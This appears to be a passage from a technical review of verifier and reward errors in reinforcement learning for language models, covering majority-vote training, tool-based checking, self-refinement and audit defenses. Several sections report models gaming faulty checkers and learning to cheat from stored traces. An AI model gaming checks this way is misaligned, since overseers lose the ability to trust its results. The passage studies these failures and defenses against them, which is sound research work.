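Errors that the model can trigger do far more damage. When a checker wrongly rewarded the keyword "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When answers were rewarded for opening with "Certainly", accuracy reached only 64.3%. But models don't exploit every weakness. Incomplete tests for MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, raised training reward by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy hardly changed, and the tests didn't accept more wrong answers as training continued over 800 steps.

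The wrong answers that a long search collects are the model's own mistakes, so the closest evidence comes from training that uses such mistakes as reference answers. This lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. It also lowered pass@k below the original model's for $k$ above 1.

Training on stored traces can also teach a model to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned six models on traces of which 1.2% contained cheating, then continued with reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance only stalled. These are small samples, but a developer who stores traces for later training should not assume that a cheating rate of about 1% is harmless.

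### Rewarding agreement

Some problems have no verifier. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a majority-vote reward for them. The model makes 64 attempts at a question, the most common final answer becomes the label, and attempts that agree with it earn a reward of 1. On the 2024 AIME, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% without using any correct answers in training. On MATH-500, it did almost as well as training on the true answers.

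At the start of training on the AIME, only 37% of the majority answers used as labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's mistakes were scattered, so when a label was wrong, most wrong attempts didn't match it and correctly received no reward.

This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because when the label is wrong, every attempt that training reinforces is wrong, even if most rewards are correct. Suppose that in 16 attempts, three give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and the other 11 give 11 different wrong answers. The vote makes the most common wrong answer the label, but 11 of the 16 rewards are still correct, because the 11 other wrong answers rightly get no reward. Under GRPO, the three attempts that match the label get an advantage of +2.08, and the two correct attempts get −0.48.

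The improvement therefore probably comes from questions where the majority answer is right, and from habits that carry over to the other questions. One of these habits may be writing shorter answers. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller model's answers shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens, under a limit of 3,072, while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points.

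Longer training can entrench a common error. Gupta and Joshi describe a majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve 0.7%, although pass@1 stayed level or rose. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal framework for telling when the vote is reliable.

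### Checking the vote

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026), Liao, Röhrich and colleagues give more weight to attempts that pass a rough check. A second model turns each attempt's reasoning into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the output with the attempt's answer. If they match, the attempt gets, for example, five votes instead of one. They reported that this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME to 20.8%, compared with 15.8% for ordinary majority-vote training. With 16 attempts per question instead of 64, the method still reached 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than majority-vote training. It beat majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

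The check was right only about 73% of the time. Giving approved attempts extra votes still helped, and was more reliable than discarding the rest. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model checked its own attempts, it scored only 16.7%, so most of its gain depended on the separate coding model. Two larger models kept most of their gain when they checked their own attempts.

Liao and colleagues also ran the same weighted vote over 16 attempts by the untrained model. This search matched the trained model's 20.8% on the AIME but used 59 times as many tokens per question. On MATH-500, the search scored 65.5%, while the trained model scored 74.6%.

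*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, June 2026) uses one model to both write and judge answers, and handles each question according to how strongly the model's answers agree. When agreement is high, the majority answer becomes the label, the model practices judging against it, and correct attempts of unusual length earn a bonus to preserve variety. When agreement is low, the model judges the leading candidates several times and skips the question if none passes more than half of the checks. When agreement is moderate, the method uses the ordinary majority vote. Training penalizes the judge more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one.

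They compared this with majority vote and with the method of *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), which rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong. The averages over six benchmarks for Qwen3-4B are:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 63.3% |
| Majority vote | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| Strong agreement only | 35.7% | 57.1% |
| Confidence-conditioned checking | 42.5% | 70.0% |
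| Correct answers | 45.6% | 70.2% |

Training on majority-vote answers raised the score by 1.4 points with one attempt but lowered it by 12 points with 16 attempts, so it made later search much less useful. Confidence-conditioned checking reversed that loss and nearly matched training on correct answers. The improvement can't be attributed to checking alone, because the method also rewards varied answers and trains for pass@k. When Li and colleagues kept the judge fixed while the writer improved, the judge's decisions got worse, so a verifier that works at the start of training may not stay good enough.

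### Learning from second attempts

A model can also learn from its own corrections without voting. In *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), a model solves a question, then solves it again with its full previous solution in the prompt, up to ten times. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the earlier solution was right.

If each step fixes a wrong answer with probability $f$ and changes a right one to wrong with probability $b$, accuracy settles where the two effects balance, at $f/(f+b)$. For Qwen3-4B on two competitions, $f$ was 3.84% and $b$ was 1.96%, which gives a limit of about 66%. Measured accuracy rose from 53.8% to 63.6% in ten steps.

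To store these gains in the weights, a frozen copy of the original model reads an earlier solution, and the model in training learns to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing that solution. It also learns to refine better, by matching the copy's predictions when the copy sees a further refinement. Averaged over three Qwen3 models and five competitions, the results form a four-way comparison:

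| | One attempt | After ten refinements |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.2% | 56.8% |
| Trained model | 56.0% | 64.1% |

Training alone added 5.8 points and refinement alone added 6.6. Together they added 13.9, which is 1.5 points more than the sum of the separate gains. That difference is about two of the roughly 150 questions, so the gains were close to additive. With the same test-time budget, the combination beat the strongest method based on majority vote by 4.8 points. All the models trained on the competition questions themselves, without the answers.

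Wu and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B on refinements raised its average accuracy from 5.7% to 12.8% on the six 2026 AIME questions where the original model's majority answer was wrong. This training corrected the majority answer on two of the six, while majority-vote training corrected none. But the majority answer was right on 80% of all 30 questions both before and after training on refinements, so two other questions must have gone from right to wrong. The method can correct a majority error, but without an outside check it can also introduce new ones. The evidence covers only mathematics and models with up to 8 billion parameters.

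### Which defenses have evidence behind them?

A second, independent check can remove wrong answers that passed the first. Suppose it rejects 90% of them and none of the correct answers. In the opening example, the wrong share then falls from two thirds to one sixth. But the second check must make different mistakes from the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a panel of nine language-model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

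A formal proof is a more independent check. JURY-RL tests the majority answer by translating it into Lean and looking for a proof. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the correct answers. The translation can still introduce errors, and the whole check had a precision of 84.5%.

The verifier should arguably also be stricter in training than in search, because a false acceptance spoils one answer in search but can teach the model to repeat the mistake in training. The evidence is indirect. In a code-generation experiment with $J$ held at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when false acceptances dominated and 16.0 when false rejections did, compared with 20.8 without errors. Khalifa and colleagues removed the inherited cheating by filtering their traces with a more trustworthy score. However, a stricter verifier also rejects more correct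 answers, which are scarce in a long search, and Liao and colleagues' results show that strict filtering with a poor verifier can backfire.

Developers can detect some false acceptances by keeping a set of tests out of both search and training. In the MBPP experiment, held-out tests showed that most of the extra training reward did not reflect real improvement. An audit of 16 sampled programs per task predicted which test suites would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst removed about half of the false acceptances. There is less evidence about errors that a model learns to exploit. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against such errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

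Auditing accepted traces can reveal failures that no test was designed to catch, as Tan's reading of the Dafny logs did. If 1.2% of traces contain cheating, a random sample of 100 has a 70% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 250 has a 95% chance. An auditor can do better by starting with the answers that took the most attempts to find. In the earlier example with 2,000 problems, all but about four of the 638 wrong answers came from the hard problems.
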